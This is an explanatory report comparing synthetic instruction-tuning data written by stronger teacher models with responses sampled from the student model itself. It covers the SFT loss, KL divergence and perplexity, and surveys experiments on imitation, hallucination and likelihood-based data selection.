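# Synthetic instruction-tuning data: responses from a stronger model compared with samples from the model being trained

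## What synthetic instruction data is and how a model learns from it

Synthetic instruction data consists of prompts and responses in which a language model wrote some or all of the text. Developers use it to teach language models to follow requests, a job that once depended on human writers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) judges that synthetic responses have largely prevailed over human-written ones at this stage of training, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. Some of the hardest reasoning problems are the exception. Developers who use synthetic responses must choose whether to generate them with a stronger model or with the model they are about to train.

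A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole response is the product of those steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before token $t$. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and sampling a response means drawing from that distribution one token at a time. Any particular long response has a very low probability, even if it is typical of the model, so most measurements use an average per token.

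Pretraining on a large amount of text produces a base model, which mostly continues text. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers train the model on a fixed set of example responses, raising the probability it gives to each token in them. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of prompts and responses. The model being trained is called the student, and a teacher is another model, usually stronger, that writes the student's training responses or scores its attempts.

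### The loss and what it pushes on

*OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on a software framework for post-training, gives the SFT loss for one example as a sum over tokens. In the notation above:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the same cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, except that it is summed over the response only. Developers mask the prompt, so the student uses it as context but isn't trained to predict it, because an assistant isn't meant to write the user's questions. In *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a supervisor of alignment research calls forgetting to mask the prompt by far the most common mistake in such work and reports seeing it in almost every project.

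According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's account of its own training experiments, the loss moves the student towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the student was to write that token itself. A model computes a raw score for every candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss raises the score of the example's token with strength $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gave it, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. A token the student gave a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one it gave a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, which is nineteen times as strong.

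Training therefore changes the student mostly where the example differs from what the student would have written. The difference may be a better step in a proof or a preference for bullet points, and the loss has no term that separates the two. The change also affects responses to other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights.

### Three separate choices

Every instruction dataset requires choosing who writes the prompts, who writes the responses, and who filters the result. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, lists these as separate jobs for a model, and developers mix them freely. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) started from passages that people had written on the web. A model wrote an instruction that each passage might answer, then picked the best pairs for training. The survey *How to Generate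 and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* classifies this method as self-improvement rather than distillation, which usually means training on a stronger model's outputs. But with the prompts masked, every token the student learned to produce from those passages came from a person, so a label like "self-improvement" can hide who wrote the responses the model is trained to produce.

Keeping the choices apart also makes experiments easier to interpret. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on responses from a 70-billion-parameter model with SFT on the student's own responses, and filtered both sets with the same correctness check. This isolates the effect of which model wrote the responses fairly well, but a stronger model can solve problems that the student cannot, so the same filter can leave the two datasets with different prompts.

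The best-known early datasets differ in which model wrote the responses. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, then a base model from OpenAI, produce its own training data. They wrote 175 seed tasks, showed the model eight instructions at a time and asked for more, removed near-duplicates, and ended with about 52,000 instructions. Only 54% of the examples in a checked sample were valid in every field, but tuning on the data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen tasks that measures overlap with reference answers. When they kept the prompts and had OpenAI's stronger InstructGPT rewrite the outputs, the tuned model did 10% better in human ratings. A few months later, in *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reused the seed tasks but took both prompts and responses from a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They paid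 under $500 for 52,000 examples and used them to tune LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta. The tuned model beat text-davinci-003 by 90 to 89 in blind comparisons on single-turn requests, judged by five student authors. It had also learned to give short answers, as text-davinci-003 did. Lambert estimates that datasets grew from about 10 million tokens for Alpaca to 500 million for Tülu 3 in 2024 and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of worked reasoning. Models also took over other jobs, such as ranking and checking answers, and by 2026 several developers were training specialist models largely to serve as teachers for one final student model.

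### How close the responses are to the student

On-policy data are responses sampled from the student's current weights. Responses from any other source are off-policy, including those from an older version of the student. In practice there is a range:

| Source of the responses | Weights that produce them | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | A teacher's | Off-policy |
| Related model | Those of a larger or sibling model in the student's family | Off-policy |
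| Self-generated data | The student's, once, before training | On-policy at the first step, off-policy as the student changes |
| Data resampled each epoch | The student's, at the start of each pass through the prompts | Approximately on-policy |
| Data sampled at every step | The student's current weights | On-policy |

Chen and colleagues tried most of this range. Their teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which belongs to the same model family as their Llama students but not their Qwen students. At the other end they used reinforcement learning, in which the student answers, a checker marks each answer, and training favours those that pass. Self-generated data was not enough to prevent forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities), but resampling the data each epoch reduced it substantially.

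It is unclear how much it helps for the teacher and student to come from the same model family. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which two teachers from one family, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, had distributions that were indistinguishable from the student's perspective. Thinking Machines needed general chat data to preserve Qwen3-8B's chat abilities while training it on company documents, and found that responses from Qwen3-8B itself worked better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B. In the first experiment the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them, so the second result is more direct evidence about SFT. It suggests that responses from another model in the same family should not be treated as equivalent to the student's own.

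Besides containing unfamiliar tokens, off-policy data doesn't train the student to continue from its own output. In the SFT loss, the student predicts each token after the example's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from whatever it just wrote, including its mistakes. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely pass through the positions a novice gets into. Lambert borrows a bound from robotics-style imitation learning. If the student errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step in the teacher's contexts, its accumulated loss over $L$ steps of its own can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$. He offers this as an analogy, because the proof counts outright disagreements between actions, whereas language models are trained on whole distributions.

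In reinforcement learning, Lambert notes, "on-policy" means data from exactly the current model, but people who train on preferences also use it for data from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. In his summary of the DeepSeek R1 recipe, he applies the term to reasoning samples that an earlier model, R1-Zero, wrote for training a base model, though these are off-policy by the strict definition. How closely training data matches a model's usual output also depends on the prompt. GPT-3 wrote the *Self-Instruct* data with worked examples in its prompt, and without them it mostly rambled, so even those responses were unlike what it would have written if given only the instruction.

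Lambert also argues that being on-policy "doesn't really apply" to instruction data, since developers use it on a base model. This argument has some merit, because a base model has no settled way of answering to lose. But many developers, including Chen and colleagues, start from a model that already follows instructions. That student already has its own way of answering, which the data may or may not match.

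### Perplexity and KL divergence

Two quantities put numbers on that agreement. Perplexity takes one text and one model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{T}\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Low perplexity means the model assigned high probability to the tokens in the text.

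Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. With $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student, the two directions are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)} \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

The KL divergence from teacher to student is called the forward KL, and the divergence from student to teacher is the reverse KL. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical. Otherwise they generally differ, because the forward KL weights disagreements by the teacher's probabilities and the reverse KL weights them by the student's. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats.

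Suppose a response can open with one of three tokens. The student favours a plain "The", and the teacher likes to begin with "Certainly".

| | "The" | "It" | "Certainly" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student $p$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Teacher $q$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1 |
| $q \ln(q/p)$ | −0.195 | −0.045 | 1.847 | 1.61 |
| $p \ln(p/q)$ | 1.362 | 0.056 | −0.132 | 1.29 |

Nearly all of the forward divergence comes from "Certainly", which the teacher often writes and the student hardly ever does. The reverse divergence comes mostly from "The", which the student writes most often and the teacher rarely does. Either opening could lead to a correct answer, so a large divergence doesn't prove that the teacher has any knowledge the student lacks.

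SFT on a teacher's samples minimises the forward direction. The average loss on such samples splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_z q(z)\log p(z) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

$H(q)$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, and training the student cannot change it. In the example, the two terms are 0.80 and 1.61, which add up to 2.41 nats, or a perplexity of about 11. The student's own samples would have a perplexity of about 2.1. Because the total includes entropy, a high perplexity can come from a teacher with varied phrasing as well as from one whose preferences differ from the student's. Methods in which the student does the sampling use the reverse direction, which Chen and colleagues connect with less forgetting.

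In the same example, the average push on each score over the teacher's samples is $q - p$, which is −0.60 for "The", −0.05 for "It" and +0.65 for "Certainly". If the samples come from the student, $q$ equals $p$ and the average push is zero. Unfiltered samples from the student therefore don't move it in any consistent direction at the first step, so anything systematic it learns has to come from filtering the samples or changing how they are drawn.

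### Data mismatch and output drift

Writers use "distribution shift" for two different things. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build post-training data, uses "distributional shift" for what happens when a model trains on responses it is unlikely to generate, and "drift" for a model's movement away from its reference version. This report uses separate names too. Data mismatch is the gap between the training responses and what the student would have written, and a developer can measure it before training. Output drift is the change in what the student writes after training, including on tasks the training data didn't cover.

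In the example, the mismatch from teacher to student is 1.61 nats. If training stops when the student is halfway to the teacher, at 0.40, 0.225 and 0.375, the KL divergence from the new student to the old one is 0.51 nats. If training continues until the student matches the teacher, the divergence is 1.61 nats, even though the dataset is the same. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect at full scale when they tuned models on self-generated data. A learning rate ten times smaller caused less forgetting but also a smaller gain on the trained task. A developer can use a mismatch score to identify a dataset that will push the student strongly, but not to predict how far the student will move or what will happen to its answers on prompts outside the dataset.

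## Choosing a stronger model or the student itself to write the responses

The main reason to use a stronger model is that it can solve problems the student cannot. A student that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts needs about 100 samples, on average, to produce one correct solution, and a student that never solves it produces none. A better teacher may need only one or two. It can also demonstrate a skill the student rarely shows, such as checking a long calculation and starting again. The teacher's responses form a fixed dataset, so the student can learn from them in one ordinary training run, with no further sampling.

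Responses from a stronger model may teach the student that model's style without its ability, use reasoning too hard for the student to reproduce, or state facts the student hasn't learned. All three problems occur, but how much they matter depends heavily on the student and on how researchers measure success.

### Copying style without ability

In early 2023 several groups tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported quality close to ChatGPT's own. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such reports more rigorously in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this data. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' outputs with ChatGPT's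 on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better.

However, the imitation models did no better than the untuned ones on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and adding data didn't help. They had learned ChatGPT's style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model tuned on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself.

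Narrow imitation worked much better. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

These scores probably exaggerate both effects. The benchmark counts only exact matches with short reference answers, so a model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs can lose points without losing knowledge. Training on thousands of short answers teaches the expected format along with any facts.

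The "false promise" verdict has held up less well than Gudibande and colleagues' warning about human ratings. The verdict was based on broad chat data and on base models that were weak by later standards, and the same study found that a larger base model helped far more than extra ChatGPT data. It also found that imitation made the models less toxic, because they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. A teacher model can pass on less visible traits too.

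### Stronger teachers and weaker students

Even among teachers, a larger model isn't reliably the better choice. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, gave the same 100,000 instructions to 19 open models and tuned five small base models on each set of responses. A GPT model then judged the tuned models' answers against those of a GPT-4 baseline. In a follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B as the student, the average win rates were:

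| Teacher family | Win rate by teacher size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 13.7%; 7B: 21.6%; 14B: 21.1%; 32B: 20.1%; 72B: 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 14.3%; 70B: 17.9%; 405B: 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 17.5%; 9B: 24.0%; 27B: 25.0% |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern the "Larger Models' Paradox", which is a strong name given that the smallest teacher came last in every family here and the largest Qwen model was the best teacher by a wide margin. The only surprising results are in the middle of the Qwen range and for the 405B Llama, though its responses did slightly better than the 70B model's when the student was a 4B model. Size is a poor guide for choosing between two good teachers, but the table doesn't show that weak teachers are better.

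The results for closely related teachers are also mixed. Gemma-2-2B did best when trained on responses from its own instruction-tuned version, which beat every larger teacher. Llama-3.1-8B did less than half as well with responses from its own instruction-tuned version as with those from Qwen2.5-72B. A related teacher seems to help only if it writes good answers.

In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored lowest of seven teachers, at 5.7 compared with 16.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge favored longer answers than GPT-4 gave. If so, the ranking partly reflects style. They did not extend the comparison to mathematics or complex reasoning.

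Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, did test mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. They tuned ten instruction-following students on solutions to 7,500 problems and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. One comparison set long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length and reconsider its steps, against short ones from Qwen2.5-32B. Another set a 72B teacher against a 3B one. These are six of the ten students:

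| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

The smallest students did worse on long solutions, and the larger ones did better. Small gaps in the average mean little because AIME, one of the five benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points.

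Two of these students also appear as teachers, so their own solutions can be compared directly with a stronger model's. Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.3 after training on its own short solutions and 59.5 after training on those of the 72B model, so a teacher more than twice its size added almost nothing. The teacher that helped was QwQ, a model of the same size with a different skill, whose long solutions raised the score to 73.0. The 3B student scored 39.4 with its own solutions and 39.7 with the 72B model's, and it scored higher than either with short solutions from the 32B model.

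Li and colleagues attribute the small students' trouble partly to limited knowledge of the subject, since a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size. A better-trained small model might therefore cope with longer reasoning, so 3B is a poor cut-off to apply to all models. They also found that the tokens that moved furthest in the students' rankings after tuning were mostly markers of style, such as "wait" and "But". Mixing one part long solutions with four parts short ones raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

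Later work on pretraining found a similar pattern. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens of web text while also training it to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, and they repeated this with 24 teachers. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised accuracy on downstream tasks by 4.3%, while an 8B teacher trained on the same amount raised it by 2.8%. However, the 8B teacher improved the student's predictions on the training corpus more. These results support the idea that a teacher can be too far ahead of its student, though a student in pretraining doesn't yet have an established way of answering that a teacher could disrupt.

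### The same compute, spent on a cheaper model

Most comparisons give each generator the same number of attempts, which favours the expensive one. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, gave them the same compute instead. Generating a token costs roughly $2P$ operations for a model with $P$ weights. If solutions have the same average length, equal budgets allow

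$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\, S_{\text{strong}}$$

samples per problem. Gemma2-9B therefore gets three attempts for every one by Gemma2-27B. The equal-length assumption matters more now that strong models often reason at length. If the 27B model wrote solutions five times as long, the 9B model would get fifteen attempts.

The extra attempts brought more problems within reach. With one attempt for the large model and three for the small one, the 9B model solved 11% more problems from the MATH dataset and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. It also more often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, by 7% in a human check. Bansal and colleagues kept the solutions with correct final answers and tuned three models for the same number of steps on each set. On MATH, the 9B model's data won every time:

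| Student | Relative gain from the 9B model's data, low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% |

In the Gemma2-9B row, the student did better on its own samples than on a stronger model's. In the last row, a student did better on a weaker model's samples than on its own, so closeness to the student can't be the whole explanation. Coverage and variety account for much of the difference. Students did worse when the researchers kept only one correct solution per problem, and worse still when they took only one attempt per problem.

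The smaller model's advantage also depends on how the budget is set and on having an answer key to check solutions against. With equal numbers of attempts, the 27B model's data was better. Without answer checking, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models were wrong, and the 27B model's data was again slightly better. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, where the price difference allowed 35 attempts from Flash for each one from Pro, Flash's data was better even without checking. Combining data from the two Gemma models helped slightly in one setting and hurt in two.

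### Facts the student does not know

A correct response can still harm the student if it states facts the student never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions such as where a place is. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts spread over ten prompts. Then they varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size.

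The model fitted known facts quickly and unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts. With half the facts unknown, it then fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. A linear fit over all the runs gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

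where the counts are the training examples the model had fitted and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. By this estimate, learning an unknown fact costs slightly more than learning a known one gains. In the extreme case, after 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model answered only 55.8% of questions about facts it had reliably known before, compared with 95.6% at the peak.

Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the facts the model didn't know. Facts the model sometimes got right should be kept, though, because training on them gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts it always got right.

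Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for invented answers to questions the student never knew. During training, the student has no stored association that links an unfamiliar question to its answer. It can still lower its loss by making a good blind guess, the same for all such questions:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{unfamiliar}}} -\log P(y)$$

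A student's best guess on an unfamiliar question is the distribution of responses to the unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those responses are confident and specific, the student learns to give such answers to other unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues tested this by tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions shifted towards B and C.

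They also labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave that answer about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. This is a problem for data from a stronger model, because the teacher answers "I don't know" to the questions it can't answer itself, while the student needs that label on the questions the student can't answer.

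Teaching the student to abstain reduces its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown facts this way, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. Its accuracy on those was 61.8%, compared with 43.0% when it answered all of them. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, while wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%.

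Newer experiments suggest that a different process makes models forget facts they used to know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the drop in newer models, at about 15 percentage points. They then taught models invented facts about either made-up but plausible names or random identifiers. The facts about plausible names damaged what the models knew about real entities, and the damage grew with the number of facts. Facts about random identifiers did almost no damage, even with a million of them. If the cause were a learned habit of guessing or a lack of storage space, both kinds should have done harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite stored ones with similar internal representations. This doesn't refute the blind-guess account, which concerns questions the model could never answer.

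When Qwen2.5-1.5B was tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset whose responses came from a stronger model, its accuracy on facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, though it ended only 2.6 points below where it started. A penalty for moving away from an early snapshot of the student cut the fall to 1.7 points without hurting instruction following. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also reduces the problem.

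Having the student write the responses might look like the obvious solution, since it can only draw on what it has learned. It doesn't work without a filter, because the student also makes things up. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of keeping training responses within the knowledge of Qwen3-4B-Base. They started from 3,468 human-written responses and tested the tuned models on, among other things, biographies of 500 people:

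| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers to factual prompts, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Base model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Human responses without claims the base model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Unchecked answers from the base model were no better than the human ones. The best method split each human response into claims and asked the base model five questions about each factual one. Another model then rewrote the response without the claims that the base model couldn't recall consistently. According to the table, this cut unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones and made the tuned model refuse half the requests. Becker and colleagues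 report that nearly all these refusals were for people the ordinary model had made things up about. The same filter would work on a stronger model's responses, so a developer can keep the teacher's explanations and structure while removing facts the student can't recall consistently.

### Preference pairs

After SFT, many developers train on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the student. As in SFT, the responses can come from the student or from another source.

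The better source can change as training proceeds. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of DPO on three models, using either existing responses from other models or new ones from the student. The same scoring model ranked both kinds. After one round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on a chat benchmark had risen from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own responses, but only to 27.7% with other models' responses. Zephyr-7B, which had only been through SFT, gained more from other models' responses, rising from 8.1% to 20.8%, compared with 13.7% with its own. In the second round, Zephyr rose from 20.8% to 33.3% with its own responses, but only to 23.8% with other models' responses again.

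Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. Early on, a model needs varied examples of good and bad answers, which it can't yet produce, and later it gains more from high-quality comparisons among its own answers. This explanation fits Zephyr well. The third model, Phi-2, gained less than half a point from the other models' responses in either round, so it adds little evidence.

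Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, compared sources across seven European languages. They had EuroLLM-9B write 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate model, and paired the best response with a clearly worse one. They then repeated the process with responses from a 3B model, aya-3B, and also ran plain SFT on the best response from each source. Averaged over the languages, the changes in EuroLLM-9B's benchmark scores after training on all seven languages together were:

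| Training method | Its own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| SFT on the best response | 0.0 | −6.8 |

The source of the responses made little difference to DPO but a large difference to SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to where the responses came from rather than to their quality, but the other generator was also a much smaller model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also provides little evidence about the effect of a stronger teacher. SFT on a model's own responses can still lower its performance, as aya-3B lost 7.4 points after SFT on the best of its own. The comparison between SFT and DPO is also uneven because SFT used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO.

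### Terms of use and the choice of source

Legal terms may prevent a developer from using the best teacher model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, for example, restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Developers should check the terms or licence of any model, including an open-weight one, before using it to generate training data.

Where several sources are available, the experiments favour different ones under different conditions:

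| Condition | Source to try first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The student lacks a skill but is capable enough to learn it | A stronger model that has the skill | Li and colleagues: 73.0 against 59.3 for a 32B student |
| The student is small and the teacher reasons at length | Short solutions, with a minority of long ones | Li and colleagues: the mixture was best for a 3B student |
| The task is narrow | A stronger model's answers to that kind of question | Gudibande and colleagues: narrow imitation succeeded where broad imitation failed |
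| Compute is limited and answers are checkable | Many samples from a cheaper model, possibly the student | Bansal and colleagues: more problems solved for the same compute |
| Nobody can check the answers | No general winner | Bansal and colleagues: the stronger Gemma won, but so did the cheaper Gemini |
| The prompts ask for facts | Any accurate source, without claims the student can't recall | Becker and colleagues: fewer false claims, but many more refusals |
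| The student already answers well and must keep its other abilities | The student, with filtering | Zhang and colleagues: no average loss for the 9B model, though the 3B model did lose |
| Preference training is starting from a weak chat model | Varied responses from other models | Sun and colleagues: Zephyr's first round |
| Preference training is further along | The student's own responses | Sun and colleagues: Llama-3, and Zephyr's second round |

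## Measuring how well a dataset fits the model before training

Developers can estimate the mismatch between a dataset and the student before training. They run the untuned student over each candidate response and record the probability it gives to every token, as in training, but without updating the weights. Researchers call the probability a model gives a text the text's likelihood under that model. Choosing responses by likelihood has worked well in some experiments and failed in others, depending largely on what the experimenters compared.

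### Scoring and choosing responses

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses to the same prompts from every source, and discard wrong answers where there is a way to check them.
2. Put each prompt and response into the format the training run will use, and run the untuned student over them once.
3. Add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt, and divide by the number of response tokens.
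4. To choose a response, take the highest average for each prompt. To choose a source, average its scores over all the prompts and compare it with the others.

Suppose three sources answer the same prompt:

| Response | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | −120 | −0.60 | 1.82 |
| B | 150 | −165 | −1.10 | 3.00 |
| C | 40 | −36 | −0.90 | 2.46 |

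Response A has the highest average log-probability per token, but C has the highest total. Each extra token lowers the total, so ranking by total favours short responses almost regardless of their content. Here the student gives C about $3 \times 10^{36}$ times the probability of A, even though A's tokens are easier for it to predict on average.

Averaging also has a weakness, because predictable padding can raise a response's average without changing the useful part of the answer. If the writer of B added 150 predictable tokens at −0.1 each, B's total would fall to −180 over 300 tokens, but its average would rise to −0.60, the same as A's.

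Scoring a candidate response takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it once. Scoring needs only a forward pass through the model, while training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Generating the candidates usually takes more compute than either scoring or training.

### Evidence for choosing familiar responses

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) examines why models often learn reasoning tasks better from model-written answers than from human ones. After training on 1,000 grade-school maths problems, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 59.7% with GPT-4's answers and 43.4% with human ones, compared with 41.3% before this training. GPT-4's longer step-by-step answers gave a slightly lower score, 57.4%, so detail didn't explain the gap. GPT-4's ordinary answers also had much lower perplexity under Mistral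 than the human ones, a property Ren and colleagues call familiarity.

In one experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 paraphrased their own answers so that versions with lower and higher perplexity could be compared, separating familiarity from content. The lower-perplexity version gave better results in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. On algebra problems, for instance, Mistral scored 30.3% with GPT-4 answers at a perplexity of 2.1 and 23.1% with versions at 4.7. However, the scores for Claude's low-perplexity answers are identical to those for its original answers, so the test seems to compare originals with paraphrases. Paraphrasing may have made the explanations worse in other ways.

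In their other tests, familiarity mattered less. Mistral's own answers, corrected by GPT-4 with as few edits as possible, had an average perplexity of 2.5, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4's answers. Yet training on the corrected answers gave better results on only two tasks, worse results on two and equal results on one. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, Mistral scored 58.6% after training on its own answers that had reached the right choice, compared with 68.0% after training on human answers, because many of its own had used bad reasoning.

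*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) reports a similar pattern across many models and tasks. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted those gains better than response length or topic similarity did.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) turned the idea into a selection method called GRAPE. It gathers responses to each prompt from several models and keeps those to which the student model assigns the highest probability. The preprint describes ranking by plain probability, which would favour short answers, but the abstract of the NeurIPS version specifies a normalised probability.

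The researchers' controlled experiment used about 80,800 coding, maths and logic prompts from the UltraInteract dataset. Six models, including Llama-3.1-405B, generated about ten times as many new responses, which the researchers filtered by final answer. They then trained four base models for one pass on the responses selected with GRAPE and on three alternatives: the dataset's original responses, responses from the 405B model alone, and three times as many responses picked at random. The table gives average scores on coding and maths benchmarks.

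| Student | Original responses | 405B model only | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE scored higher in every comparison. Its headline gains of 13.8 points over the strongest teacher and 17.3 over the tripled data both come from Qwen2.5-7B. The other students gained between 2.7 and 9.8 points. Qwen's gain over the original responses is less certain because two of its nine scores with those responses are identical to the 3B Llama's, which looks like a copying error.

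On average, adding responses without selecting them never beat the original dataset, though it tied with it for Mistral. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that a Llama 3 model scored 49% on API-Bank, a test of tool use, after training on six kinds of synthetic responses together, but 54.7% after training on the best kind alone.

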